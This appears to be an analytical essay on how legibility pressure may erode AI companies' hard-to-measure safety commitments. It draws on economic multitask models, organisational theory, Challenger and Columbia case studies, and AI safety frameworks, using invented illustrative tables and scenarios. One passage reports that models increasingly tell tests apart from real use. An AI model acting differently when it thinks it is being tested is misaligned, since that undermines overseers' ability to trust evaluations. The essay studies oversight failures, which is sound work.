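# Legibility pressure and the erosion of hard-to-measure safety commitments in companies

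## What the claim says and how it could be false

Legibility pressure is the push on a company to state and pursue its goals in forms that managers, investors and regulators can check and compare. Some goals fit such forms easily and others hardly at all, and Google had both kinds in 2026. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September that the company's new flagship AI model was "rolling out soon", and announced its release on 13 October. Anyone could check the release date and see that it was late. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the model came "after months of delays", with Google trying to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic.

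Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) states the company's other goal. Once a model can help someone do severe harm, Google will treat it as fit for outside release only if safeguards have brought the remaining risk to "an acceptable level". Google judges this by how well the safeguards work, how wide the release is, how often similar harm has happened before and what rival models already let people do. It concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out Google's approach to the model's safety on the day of release, so an outsider can confirm that Google addressed the subject, but it is much harder to confirm that the risk was acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field with over a hundred contributors,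 found no established mechanism for validating such decisions before release.

The claim is that legibility pressure erodes promises like the one about acceptable risk. Managers and investors notice at once when a model is late, but they have no way to tell when a risk has become slightly less acceptable.

### Legibility, metric fixation and Goodhart's law

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described premodern states as "partially blind" because they knew little about their subjects' wealth, land or even identity. States therefore imposed fixed surnames, standard measures and land registers. These gave places what Scott called legibility, meaning that an official could understand them without having lived there.

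Scott summarised the book's main example, a forest, in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010). Officials in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony reduced the forest to one number, the revenue its timber could yield each year. Their accounts left out fodder, thatch, fruit, medicinal bark and nearly all the wildlife. Foresters then replanted with a single species, all of one age, in straight rows, to make the forest easier to count and manage. Yields held steady at low cost for nearly a century. Then the soil that the old forest had built up became depleted, and growth fell steeply. The harm came from rebuilding the forest to match the accounts, not from the omissions themselves. Scott thought large companies were at least as prone to this as states, though for companies "simplification must pay".

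Legibility can be useful, as Scott's own example shows. People at each end of a road in Connecticut name it after the town at the other end. This works for them, but an ambulance driver needs a single name, "Route 77". The economist Brad DeLong, replying to the essay, argued that states cannot protect places they cannot see. The same may be true of safety promises, since outsiders can defend a promise only if they can see when a company breaks it.

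Numbers affect behaviour more when rewards depend on them. The historian Jerry Z. Muller (2018), in an article adapted from his book *The Tyranny of Metrics*, defined metric fixation as the beliefs that standardized numbers can and should replace judgement built on experience, and that the best way to motivate people is to reward or punish them by those numbers. A police department that uses crime reports to decide where to send patrol cars is using them only to diagnose a problem. If it bases promotions on the crime rate, some officers will stop recording crimes or will downgrade them to misdemeanours.

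Those officers are gaming a measured task. Muller also describes people neglecting unmeasured tasks, which is closer to what critics allege about safety promises. For example, teachers drop untested subjects, and chief executives cut research and staff training to lift quarterly profits. His evidence is thin in places, and Undark's 2018 review objected that he relies too much on anecdotes, such as one British fund manager who stopped paying executives bonuses. That is a good reason to state the claim about AI companies in a form that data could contradict.

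Goodhart's law, in its popular version, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the original version in 1975, after central banks had begun to set policy using monetary indicators that had moved with inflation. According to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), the link broke down in most of the countries that did this once the indicator became a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, because training on data that includes the test items makes the score reflect that training more and the underlying ability less.

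*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the measure further does not help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how the discrepancy between measure and goal is distributed. If the distribution has a long tail, meaning that very large discrepancies are not especially rare, optimizing the measure can harm the goal.

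All of this assumes a measure that someone can target. A promise to keep risk acceptable barely has one, so the danger is closer to the neglect Muller describes than to Goodhart's law.

### What safety frameworks promise

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on testing its models for severe risks and what it will do with the results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that publish a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had pledged to do so, and four more joined later.

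Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold, the company must add safeguards or stop. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, set one threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Safeguards typically include tighter security, limits on who can use the model and for what, and live monitoring. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting a release in nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

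Some parts of an if-then commitment are easier for an outsider to check than others. Whether a company ran its tests before release is a fairly plain matter of fact. Whether the model crossed the threshold is less plain. xAI and Magic rely on numerical benchmarks to decide this, while Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they give it flexibility. The hardest part to check is whether the safeguards then made the risk acceptable. The test results may also be getting harder to trust, since Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

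Law pushes companies toward commitments that are easier to check. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for risk tiers that "are measurable", and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. Ease of measurement also affects which fields a company evaluates. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists energy, robotics and weapons development among the fields in which automated research could be dangerous. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because that field is "more tractable to assess".

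### Four forms of erosion

A company can erode a commitment by deleting it or by weakening its wording. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of the frameworks and treated a commitment as weaker if, for instance, it moved from "must" toward "may" or lost a named item from the list of things it covered. Zhu distinguished deletion from relocation, in which the commitment leaves the framework but remains in a companion document.

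A company can also erode a commitment without changing its wording, by giving the work too few resources. For example, it might promise a tenth of its computing power to safety research and supply a fiftieth. Or it may have the resources and still not do what it said. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a model card, the document in which a developer publishes its test results and the model's limits, in apparent violation of promises to governments. Google DeepMind replied that the model had undergone testing before release. Few broken promises are easier to spot than a missing document, so this case counts slightly against the claim.

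Comparing texts can show only that a commitment was deleted or weakened. Finding out whether it was underfunded or never carried out requires observing the company, and even then nobody can tell whether the company broke a promise that can't be measured. This biases the evidence, because vague commitments could look durable on paper. A word like "acceptable" may survive every revision because it never forced the company to do anything, while the company rewrites a precise promise as soon as it becomes a constraint.

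Any of the four can happen openly or quietly. Zhu calls a textual change announced if a reader of the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. The change is partially announced if the account names the commitment or its class but not the direction or substance of the change, and silent if the account names neither the commitment nor its class. Anthropic, for example, publicly argued for its new approach when it gave up a promise to pause development. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces that promise to the first version of the policy.

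A company may leave changes out of its changelog without meaning to hide them. Zhu borrows the idea of structural secrecy from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which specialisation keeps any one part of an organisation from seeing the whole. The people who write the changelog record the changes they intended and leave out those they didn't notice. They would then omit strengthened and weakened promises at similar rates, whereas a company keeping up appearances would omit the weakened ones more often.

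### The prediction and its rivals

The testable claim is that, among commitments that require a company to give up the same amount of money, time and sales, those that are harder to measure survive less often. A commitment is hard to measure to the extent that two informed outsiders with the same access could disagree about whether the company had kept it. It survives if the company does not weaken its wording, pays for the work and does it.

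"At equal cost" is the most important condition in the claim, because expensive promises are often hard to check as well. If a company stops promising to hold back risky models but keeps publishing safety documents, either cost or difficulty of measurement can explain the change. Cheap promises that are hard to check and expensive promises that are easy to check help separate the two explanations. These are the two middle rows of this table of invented examples.

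| Promise | Cost | Checking | Outcome if hard measurement is the cause | Outcome if cost is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety document on release day | Low | Easy | Survives | Survives |
| Give dissenting staff a serious hearing | Low | Hard | Erodes | Survives |
| Give outside testers sixty days before each release | High | Easy | Survives | Erodes |
| Hold back a model until its risk is acceptable | High | Hard | Erodes | Erodes |

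The companies' own statements support cost under competition as the explanation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restated the company's promise of measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". A year later, Anthropic wrote that this promise had applied whatever other developers did, and attributed its change of policy to "a collective action problem" in which, if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Google likewise writes that some of its safeguards would reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. Both companies have an interest in this explanation, but it can be tested. If it is right, companies should drop costly promises first, however easy they are to check, and should drop them when rivals pull ahead. Anthropic has also made a further test possible by adopting some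 commitments that apply only when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. If competitors did so and Anthropic then kept to the stricter standard, that would point to cost, because acceptable risk would be no easier to measure than before.

Companies also say that they revise their policies because they have learned something. Anthropic (2026), announcing its new policy, wrote that it had learned a great deal about the old one's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of using it, and Google expects its framework to "evolve substantially". If learning drives the revisions, a company should be able to name what it learned, and it should tighten some promises and loosen others. In Zhu's count, three quarters of the traced changes weaken or remove a commitment, which fits this explanation poorly. The explanation would fit better if the early frameworks were generally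 too strict, which is possible because companies wrote them before anyone had tried to keep such promises.

Learning is also hard to distinguish from legibility pressure. One reason Anthropic gives for a looser structure is that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a risk threshold. If a company drops a threshold after discovering that nobody can measure it, the company has learned something, but it has also eroded a commitment because the commitment was hard to measure. Replacing the threshold with a better approximation of the same goal suggests learning, while replacing it with something countable suggests legibility pressure. Anthropic now sets public goals and grades its own progress on them, which outsiders can tally, but it also publishes risk reports, which rest on argument, so the evidence from its replacements is mixed.

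The last rival view reverses the prediction, because it holds that measuring a goal damages it. France once taxed houses by their doors and windows, which were a good guide to a house's size until peasants began to build with as few openings as possible. Scott writes in an essay for Cato Unbound that this harmed rural health for more than a century. On this view, a safety goal with a numerical target would fare worse than one left to judgement. The company would hit the target and keep the commitment in its framework while the protection weakened. Evidence for this would be a score that improves after it becomes a target while independent checks on the same danger do not improve. Better measures are the cure if promises erode because they are hard to measure, but more measurement will make things worse if this rival view is right.

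The claim is false if, among similarly burdensome promises, the hard-to-measure ones last as long as the easy-to-measure ones, both on paper and in practice. AI companies offer few clean comparisons because only a dozen or so publish safety frameworks, no one assigned their commitments at random, and outsiders can seldom tell how burdensome a promise is to keep.

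## Economic models of work that is only partly measured

Economists have modelled this problem inside a single firm, where an employee has two tasks and the employer can measure only one. The standard treatment, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), begins with a dispute over teachers' pay. Supporters of paying teachers by test scores expected them to work harder. Opponents expected teachers to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the narrow skills in the tests, and thought a fixed wage would do less harm. The opponents were describing what economists call the multitask problem, in which rewarding a measured task draws effort away from an unmeasured one done by the same person.

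### The multitask model

The employee puts effort e₁ into task one and e₂ into task two. The firm sees a noisy measure of e₁, x = e₁ + ε, where ε is random error with mean zero and variance σ₁². It has no measure of e₂. Pay is linear in x, with a fixed wage plus a bonus of α₁ per unit. Because x is noisy, the bonus makes pay uncertain. For an employee with risk aversion r, this uncertainty is as bad as losing ½·r·α₁²·σ₁² in cash.

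Effort costs the employee C(e₁, e₂) and brings the firm a benefit of B(e₁, e₂). The employee works at task one until another unit of effort costs as much as the bonus pays. Nobody pays for task two, so the employee works at it until another unit would begin to be a burden. That point need not be zero, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people take some pleasure in work up to a limit. The firm, knowing all this, picks the bonus that makes the benefit as large as possible after subtracting the costs of effort and risk. (The fixed wage only settles how the two sides share the gain.) The best bonus is

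α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the firm's benefit from one more unit of effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the employee does more of it. C₁₂ measures how much more tiring one task becomes as the employee does more of the other.

The numerator is the net value to the firm of getting one more unit of effort on task one. The firm gains B₁, but the employee cuts back on task two by C₁₂/C₂₂ units, each worth B₂. The denominator accounts for risk. The term in brackets is the increase in bonus needed to get that extra unit, and a bigger bonus exposes the employee to more of the noise.

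Suppose a unit of effort on either task is worth 4 to the firm, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1, and r·σ₁² is 1. If the tasks don't interfere, C₁₂ is zero and the best bonus is 2. If C₁₂ is 0.5, so that each unit of effort added to task one takes half a unit from task two, the best bonus falls to 1.14. Even if task one were then measured without noise, the best bonus would be 2, compared with 4 if task two did not exist. With the same interference, the best bonus would be negative if task two were worth more than 8 a unit.

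C₁₂ can also be negative, meaning that doing one task makes the other easier. With C₁₂ at −0.5, the best bonus rises to 3.43 because paying for task one also increases work on task two. Whether the multitask problem arises therefore has to be tested for each pair of tasks.

Neglect is most severe when the tasks compete completely for the employee's time. Suppose the employee's cost of effort is ½t² − 10t, where t is total effort. The marginal cost is t − 10, so the employee will do ten units without any bonus and doesn't mind how the firm divides them. The firm's benefit is 4√e₁ + 4√e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the effort on each task. If the firm pays a fixed wage and asks for five units on each task, its benefit is 17.9.

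Now the firm adds a bonus of 2 for each unit of task one. The employee works until t − 10 equals 2, which is 12 units, and puts all 12 into task one, since every unit spent on task two would forgo the bonus. The benefit falls from 17.9 to 4√12, or 13.9, even though the firm is paying for more effort. To get back to 17.9 from task one alone, the firm would need 20 units, which would take a bonus of 10 per unit.

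In this example, even a bonus of one hundredth would move all the effort to task one. Real employees presumably shift more gradually, as in the general formula, and economists have since run laboratory and factory tests to measure how much effort they shift.

### Weak bonuses and separate jobs

A sensible firm in this example would pay the fixed wage and take its 17.9 rather than pay the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom were trying to explain why firms so seldom pay by results. They argued that firms hold back from doing so to protect the work they cannot measure. People who cite the model as proof that firms neglect such work often miss this.

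Their example is home remodelling, where contracts rarely penalise lateness, although delays are common and miserable for the homeowner. Commercial construction contracts often include such penalties. The difference, they argue, is that commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so a deadline won't tempt the builder to do shoddy work. Similarly, in fast food, people who ran franchised McDonald's and Burger King restaurants kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus. Franchisees have a reason to look after the long-term value of the business because they own it. A large bonus on sales would make salaried managers, who have no such stake, even less likely to look after it.

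The firm can also separate the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider two identical employees and many small tasks, and find that each task should belong to only one person. One employee should get the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weaker bonuses and a lighter workload, and the other should get the easiest, with stronger bonuses. In the worked example, two employees who both split their time for a fixed wage would produce a benefit of 25.3. If each takes one task and the firm pays the bonus of 2 on task one, the benefit is 26.5, and the bonus no longer harms task two, which keeps its ten units. The bonus is still too high, because the extra effort costs the employee 2 and adds only 1.2 to the benefit. A bonus of about 0.6 would be worth paying if the employee did not mind the risk.

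Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model "exaggerates" how freely a firm can group tasks. For example, a firm may be unable to assign a machinist's speed and care to different people.

A third remedy is to forbid the competing activity instead of offering greater rewards for the work it displaces. In their account, the rigid rules of bureaucracies are a reasonable response to work that is hard to measure and reward. A rule against releasing an AI model before a safety review would be an example, provided that the people with a reason to release the model cannot waive the rule.

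### A safety team in a company that sells products

The multitask model predicts that people will neglect unmeasured work only where someone rewards the measured work. Whether AI companies do this can only be inferred here, because the model was built for ordinary workplaces and does not describe how any AI company pays its staff.

A separate safety team on plain salaries is close to the best arrangement under the model, because its members have no sales targets to distract them. But an executive responsible for both tasks still decides how much computing power the team gets and whether its objections can delay a release. If the board and investors reward that executive for revenue and release dates, the executive is in the same position as the employee with the bonus, and separating the jobs lower down does not help. A company also cannot hand all of safety to one team, because the engineers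 who train an AI system affect how safe it is during the same hours and often through the same decisions.

A company might reward product work too heavily even if it understood the problem. *Bonus Culture*, by Bénabou and Tirole, combines the multitask model with competition between employers for talented staff. In the model, competition drives up performance pay, which shifts effort away from long-term investment, risk management and cooperation. The resulting loss can be larger than under a single dominant employer, who keeps incentives weak to hold down pay. A cap on bonuses can help. The model is not about AI, but it shows why a sensible firm might not simply pay a fixed wage, since the firm could lose its best people to a rival that offers performance pay.

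All of this assumes that the firm itself wants task two done. Suppose instead that most of the benefit of a safer model goes to outsiders, so that B₂, which counts only the firm's own benefit, is close to zero. The formula then gives no reason to hold down the bonus on product work. Even a perfect measure of safety would change nothing by itself, because the firm would not want to pay for safety. Under this rival explanation, safety work suffers because it costs the company more than it earns. In both cases, outsiders see a company that rewards product work heavily and safety work hardly at all. The difference would show once a good measure of safety became available. A company that had neglected safety because it could not measure it should start to reward it, while a company that did not value safety would do so only if customers or regulators used the measure to put pressure on it.

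### Promises that only reputation enforces

In the multitask model, a court could enforce the bonus because the firm and the employee can both show the court x. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, study a bonus that can't be enforced this way. A firm promises an employee a bonus of b for good work. Both can see whether the work was good, but neither can prove it to anyone else, so the firm can always claim that the work was poor and keep the money. If it does, the employee never trusts it again.

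Breaking the promise gains the firm b, once. Keeping it preserves an expected profit of V(b) in every later period. If the firm discounts the future at a rate d, that stream of profit is worth V(b)/d today, and the promise holds as long as

V(b)/d ≥ b

In the paper's numerical example, a bonus of 1 would produce the ideal amount of effort. The firm can credibly promise that bonus at a discount rate of 5%. At 7%, the largest credible bonus is about 0.89, and at 10% no promise is credible. A high discount rate can represent impatience or a fair chance that the relationship will soon end. A company that expected its market to be won or lost within a few years would therefore find it harder to make credible promises, even if its managers were sincere.

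Baker and colleagues apply this to IBM, which had long maintained a policy of lifetime employment. As the prospects of its mainframe business worsened, the company began early-retirement programmes that, according to press accounts, were not always voluntary. It then reorganised into units that it judged by revenue, profit, cash and returns. The measurement followed the broken promise, as a substitute for trust that had already gone. Someone who saw only the end result might easily have concluded that the metrics had caused IBM to abandon its commitment. The case is also compatible with a simpler explanation, that IBM could no longer afford the promise. The paper presents its cases as consistent with the theory, which is weaker evidence than a test.

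Formal measures can undermine or support a firm's trust-based promises to its employees. If a firm could do well using a formal measure alone, losing its employees' trust would do it little harm, and it would be more tempted to break its word. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) report that good enough formal contracts can make every trust-based promise impossible, including promises that would otherwise have produced the best possible result. But if the measure is too crude to support a profitable contract by itself, adding it makes the relationship more valuable, so the firm has more to lose by breaking its word. In their example, at a discount rate of 9%, there is a range of cases in which a formal contract and a promise work only in combination.

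For decades, workers at Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, earned about half their pay from piece rates and half from a year-end bonus based on their supervisors' judgement. The bonuses took half of the company's profits before tax and bonuses, so it could have gained a great deal by withholding them. Baker and colleagues think the company kept paying because the piece rates helped make its workers so productive that keeping their trust was worth more than the money it would have saved.

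Safety tests that outsiders can count might make a company's whole safety effort more valuable to customers, giving the company more reason to honour its vaguer promises. Alternatively, the tests might satisfy customers and regulators so completely that the company no longer needs their trust on anything else.

Employees in this model always notice when the firm breaks its word, but the public often would not. The following extension is only an illustration with invented numbers. Let G be what a company gains by breaking a promise, L the value of the trust it would lose if outsiders noticed, and q the chance that they notice. The company keeps the promise as long as G is no greater than q·L. Here are the four invented promises from the earlier table, with L set at 100.

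| Promise | Gain from breaking it (G) | Chance of notice (q) | Expected loss (q·L) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety document on release day | 1 | 90% | 90 | Kept |
| Give dissenting staff a serious hearing | 1 | 5% | 5 | Kept |
| Give outside testers sixty days before each release | 10 | 90% | 90 | Kept |
| Hold back a model until its risk is acceptable | 10 | 5% | 5 | Broken |

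The company breaks only the promise that is both expensive to keep and hard to check. Cost and difficulty of measurement therefore act together, because a company needs both a motive to break a promise and a chance of getting away with it. If competition made every breach ten times as profitable, the company would keep only the promise to publish a document. But when two promises cost the same to keep, the company breaks the one that is harder to check either first or at the same time as the other.

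The chance that someone notices a broken promise also depends on who is looking. A team that expects a share of computing power, as OpenAI's safety researchers did, can tell whether it has arrived long before the public can. Vague promises also hurt an honest company, because outsiders may suspect it of breaking a promise it kept, which reduces the reward for keeping its word.

### One objective or several

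Management writers have drawn opposite lessons from this difficulty. In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of his 1975 article, Kerr (1995) argues that organisations routinely reward something other than what they want. For example, they hope for total quality but reward shipping on schedule, even with defects, and they hope to hear bad news early but reward people for reporting good news, true or not.

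His fullest case is an insurance company that judged the accuracy of its claims staff by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained, but overpaid ones usually kept quiet, so new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" An outstanding worker got a 5% raise and an ordinary one 4%, but anyone absent three times in six months lost the whole raise, and the company got good attendance.

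Kerr blames this partly on managers' fascination with objective criteria and partly on some kinds of work being easier to see. He also lists hypocrisy, by which he means that the organisation may be getting what it wanted all along, which is the case where B₂ is near zero. He recommends that managers find out what they currently reward, then change the rewards to favour the behaviour they hope for.

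This is hard if nobody can measure the behaviour. Kerr treats the mismatch between what is rewarded and what is wanted as a mistake that managers can correct, whereas for Holmstrom and Milgrom the best available correction may be to reward the measured task less. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises much of the research that followed Kerr for treating measurement and pay as enough to obtain a behaviour, and for neglecting the other ways companies can influence their staff. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, argue that the mismatch is not always folly, because organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once and may do well to reward one while hoping for the other.

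The economist Michael Jensen argued in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001) that having multiple goals is itself the problem, because nobody can maximise two things at once without knowing how much of one to give up for the other. Managers who must serve shareholders, employees, customers and the community, with no rule for making trade-offs, can justify almost any decision and so cannot be held accountable. Jensen wanted companies to have a single objective, their total long-run market value. He thought they should treat employees and customers well because that value depends on it, and leave governments to make rules about harms that the market does not price.

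The two readings lead to different AI safety policies. A follower of Kerr would change what the company rewards, so that an executive who delayed a dangerous release did better than one who did not. A follower of Jensen would regard a company's promise to pursue both profit and acceptable risk as unenforceable, and would want the state to set the limit on risk. But Jensen's single objective still has the multitask problem, because long-run value is hard to observe. If the board judges a manager by this quarter's share of that value, the manager has the same reason to neglect the rest.

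## How organizational theory explains drift from stated goals

In the economic models, people neglect unmeasured work because other work is better rewarded. Sociologists and safety researchers have studied organisations that drifted from a goal even though most members still believed in it and nobody had decided to give it up. If this can happen in an AI company, a broken safety promise is poor evidence that the company never meant to keep it.

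Suppose an AI company promises not to release a model until five reviewers have tested it for three weeks and agree that its risk is acceptable. The executives are sincere, and the reviewers are competent and can delay a release. Organizational theory describes at least four ways this review could still become a formality.

### Decoupling

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations have so many departments and procedures with little connection to their daily work because outsiders expect them. Laws, professions and public opinion define what a proper organisation looks like, and one that looks right gets money and trust whether or not its procedures do any good. Their examples include safety programmes.

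These expectations are too general to fit every task, so following every procedure would often get in the way of the work, and close inspection would expose the mismatch. Organisations therefore decouple their procedures from their work. They keep the procedures, leave the work to professionals, make their goals vague and avoid collecting embarrassing figures. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals define their goal as treating patients rather than curing them, and try to ignore information on cure rates.

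The safety review would start to decouple at the first release where the reviewers disagreed about whether the risk was acceptable and a written record of the disagreement would alarm customers. At the next release, they would settle their doubts informally with the engineers and record only that the review took place. Before long, people at the release meeting would stop asking what the review found and ask only whether it had finished. The company would keep the panel, the three-week review and the signatures. Much real safety work might also continue, because engineers who believe in the promise would try to keep it without the panel's help. Meyer and Rowan call this sort of good faith "in no way fraudulent". Boards and government agencies help sustain it, since they too prefer to take credentials at face value.

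Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling where outsiders cannot easily judge the product, as with schools and research units. They expect less of it among carmakers, because customers and governments can inspect each car. But they also argue that an organisation's output can become easier or harder to judge over time. American schools once gave fairly specific training, which people judged by strict standards of efficiency, and later moved to vaguely defined services. An AI company could likewise make a promise vague because it has stopped keeping it. An outsider would then wrongly conclude that the promise eroded because it was hard to measure.

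Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish this gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, in which an organisation follows its policy fully but fails to achieve the purpose. In the example, the reviewers run every test for the full three weeks, but the tests date from an earlier generation of models and miss what the new models can do. A gap between means and ends is most likely where outsiders have trouble seeing a practice and tracing and measuring its effects.

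Bromley and Powell point out that demands for accountability and transparency push organisations to bring their practices into line with their policies. But practices can match policies without achieving their purpose. If regulators required proof that every review lasted three weeks, the company would provide it, but the tests would still be out of date.

Companies can resist decoupling. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) examines how some keep their social responsibility work tied to its effects. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where nobody coordinated the response across the firm, some of the decoupling was deliberate and some arose without anyone intending it.

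### Normalization of deviance and structural secrecy

Diane Vaughan's 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* explains the space shuttle Challenger disaster through the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from their own standards because they have lived with it safely so far. The shuttle broke apart after launch in January 1986 because hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Psych Safety's summary of the book, which has the same title, describes Vaughan's central aim as refuting the usual account, in which managers under schedule pressure knowingly overrode their engineers.

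Vaughan's chapter in *NASA Cultures* (2006) traces how NASA came to accept O-ring erosion on the space shuttle. The design allowed no erosion, but it appeared on the second flight. Engineers examined the damage and calculated that the joint could tolerate more, and NASA's decision to fly again became the precedent. Later flights without erosion made it look as if the engineers had fixed the problem, while frequent erosion came to seem normal for the joint.

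The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), whose chapter on this history Vaughan largely wrote, compares the engineers' record of past flights to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to fit ever larger deviations. After a launch in January 1985 that followed three very cold nights, engineers found that gas had got past the main O-ring and reached the backup. They realised they needed data on cold weather, but they put off the work because such cold seemed unlikely to recur. When it did recur a year later, they had no test results to show the danger.

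NASA repeated the pattern before it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Foam insulation had been breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the shuttle for years. In October 2002 a large piece struck a booster, and managers classified the problem lower than earlier losses of the same kind of foam. They set the deadline for corrective action after the next flight, then postponed it until after the following one, Columbia's last.

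Suppose the safety review policy requires a model to refuse every dangerous request in a test, and one model gives in to 2 out of 100. The reviewers study both failures, conclude that a separate filter would have caught them and approve the release, and no harm follows. When the next model gives in to 4, they compare it with the previous model's 2 rather than with the zero the policy requires. Structural secrecy makes it harder for anyone else to object. The testers know they ran out of time for the hardest requests, but the reviewers read only a two-page summary, and the executives see only the five signatures on the approval.

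The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports that NASA halted launches, sometimes for months, over wiring faults and cracked parts that had a clear connection to losing a shuttle. Under the same tight budget and schedule, the agency kept flying when the danger was ambiguous. Few case histories come this close to comparing clear and ambiguous dangers at equal cost, and this one favours difficulty of measurement as the cause. The comparison is imperfect. The board already knew that the foam and the O-rings had killed crews when it sorted the signals into strong and weak. It also found that schedule and budget influenced NASA's response to those two problems as much as the official definitions of risk did.

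### Drift toward the boundary of safe operation

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as moving within three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. Managers cut costs to avoid economic failure, and staff find easier ways to do their jobs to avoid overwork. Both pressures move work toward the limit of safe performance, which people may not notice until they have crossed it.

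Several layers of protection make drift harder to notice, because a breach of one layer has no visible effect while the others hold. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, the people responsible for its cargo, passengers, schedule and docking had each been trying to save time or money, and none could see the whole operation. Rasmussen thought that preventing the final error would have achieved little, since some other ordinary slip would probably have caused the accident later.

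The reviewers in the example might shorten their review from three weeks to two because the engineers also test for danger. The engineers drop some of their tests because they know the reviewers will check the model. The security team postpones an upgrade because two other teams are checking the model. Each decision is reasonable if the other protections are intact, but together they remove most of what the company promised.

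In this account, cost pressure moves organizations toward the limit of safe operation, and safety gives way instead of the budget because that limit is hard to measure and so goes unseen. Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would last, because people adapt to them, and thought safety campaigns work only as long as someone keeps up the pressure. He preferred to identify the limits of safe operation and make them visible to the people working near them.

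That remedy is a kind of measurement, but it differs from legibility, which serves people at a distance. Rasmussen quotes a marine official who feared for safety at sea because banks and investors were replacing shipping professionals in running ships. Distant owners can follow safety by counting injuries when accidents are small and frequent, but a refinery with few injuries can still explode. Rasmussen wrote that for very rare disasters, companies have to rely on models that predict what could go wrong.

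### Learning from what is near and visible

Levinthal and March (1993) argue in *The Myopia of Learning* that learning from experience makes companies short-sighted, so they neglect the long run, the effects on the larger system around them, and failures. Improving what a company already does brings quick, certain returns close at hand, so it does more of the same. Returns from anything else tend to come later, if at all, and often go to someone else.

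A release brings in revenue within weeks, while the harm that a safety review prevents would have come later, if at all, and probably to outsiders. Suppose each release carries a 2% chance of disaster. The company would get through ten releases without one 82% of the time. If the chance were only 0.1%, it would do so 99% of the time. Ten releases without a disaster are therefore weak evidence of which risk the company is running, but its executives are likely to take them as proof that its models are safe and the review is longer than it needs to be. Levinthal and March similarly expect experience to make nuclear safety engineers overconfident, because it so rarely includes a disaster.

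Companies promote people who have succeeded, some of whom were lucky, so those who decide how long a safety review should be will tend to underestimate risk. Skilled engineers can make this worse by quietly repairing faults that the reviewers missed, which gives executives less reason to improve the review.

This complicates the rival explanation that companies revise their promises because they have learned something. The executives who shorten the review may be sincere, and they have learned something, but from the wrong evidence. *The Myopia of Learning* proposes how this could happen but does not measure how often it does.

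### Audits and rankings

All four mechanisms can operate without anyone outside the company measuring the review, so an obvious response is to have someone audit it. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's systems for controlling its work rather than the work itself. Organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. An auditor of the safety review would look for minutes, checklists and signatures, and the reviewers would spend part of their three weeks producing them. The company might leave this paperwork to a few compliance staff while everyone else carried on as before, or the reviewers might come to see a complete file as the purpose of their job.

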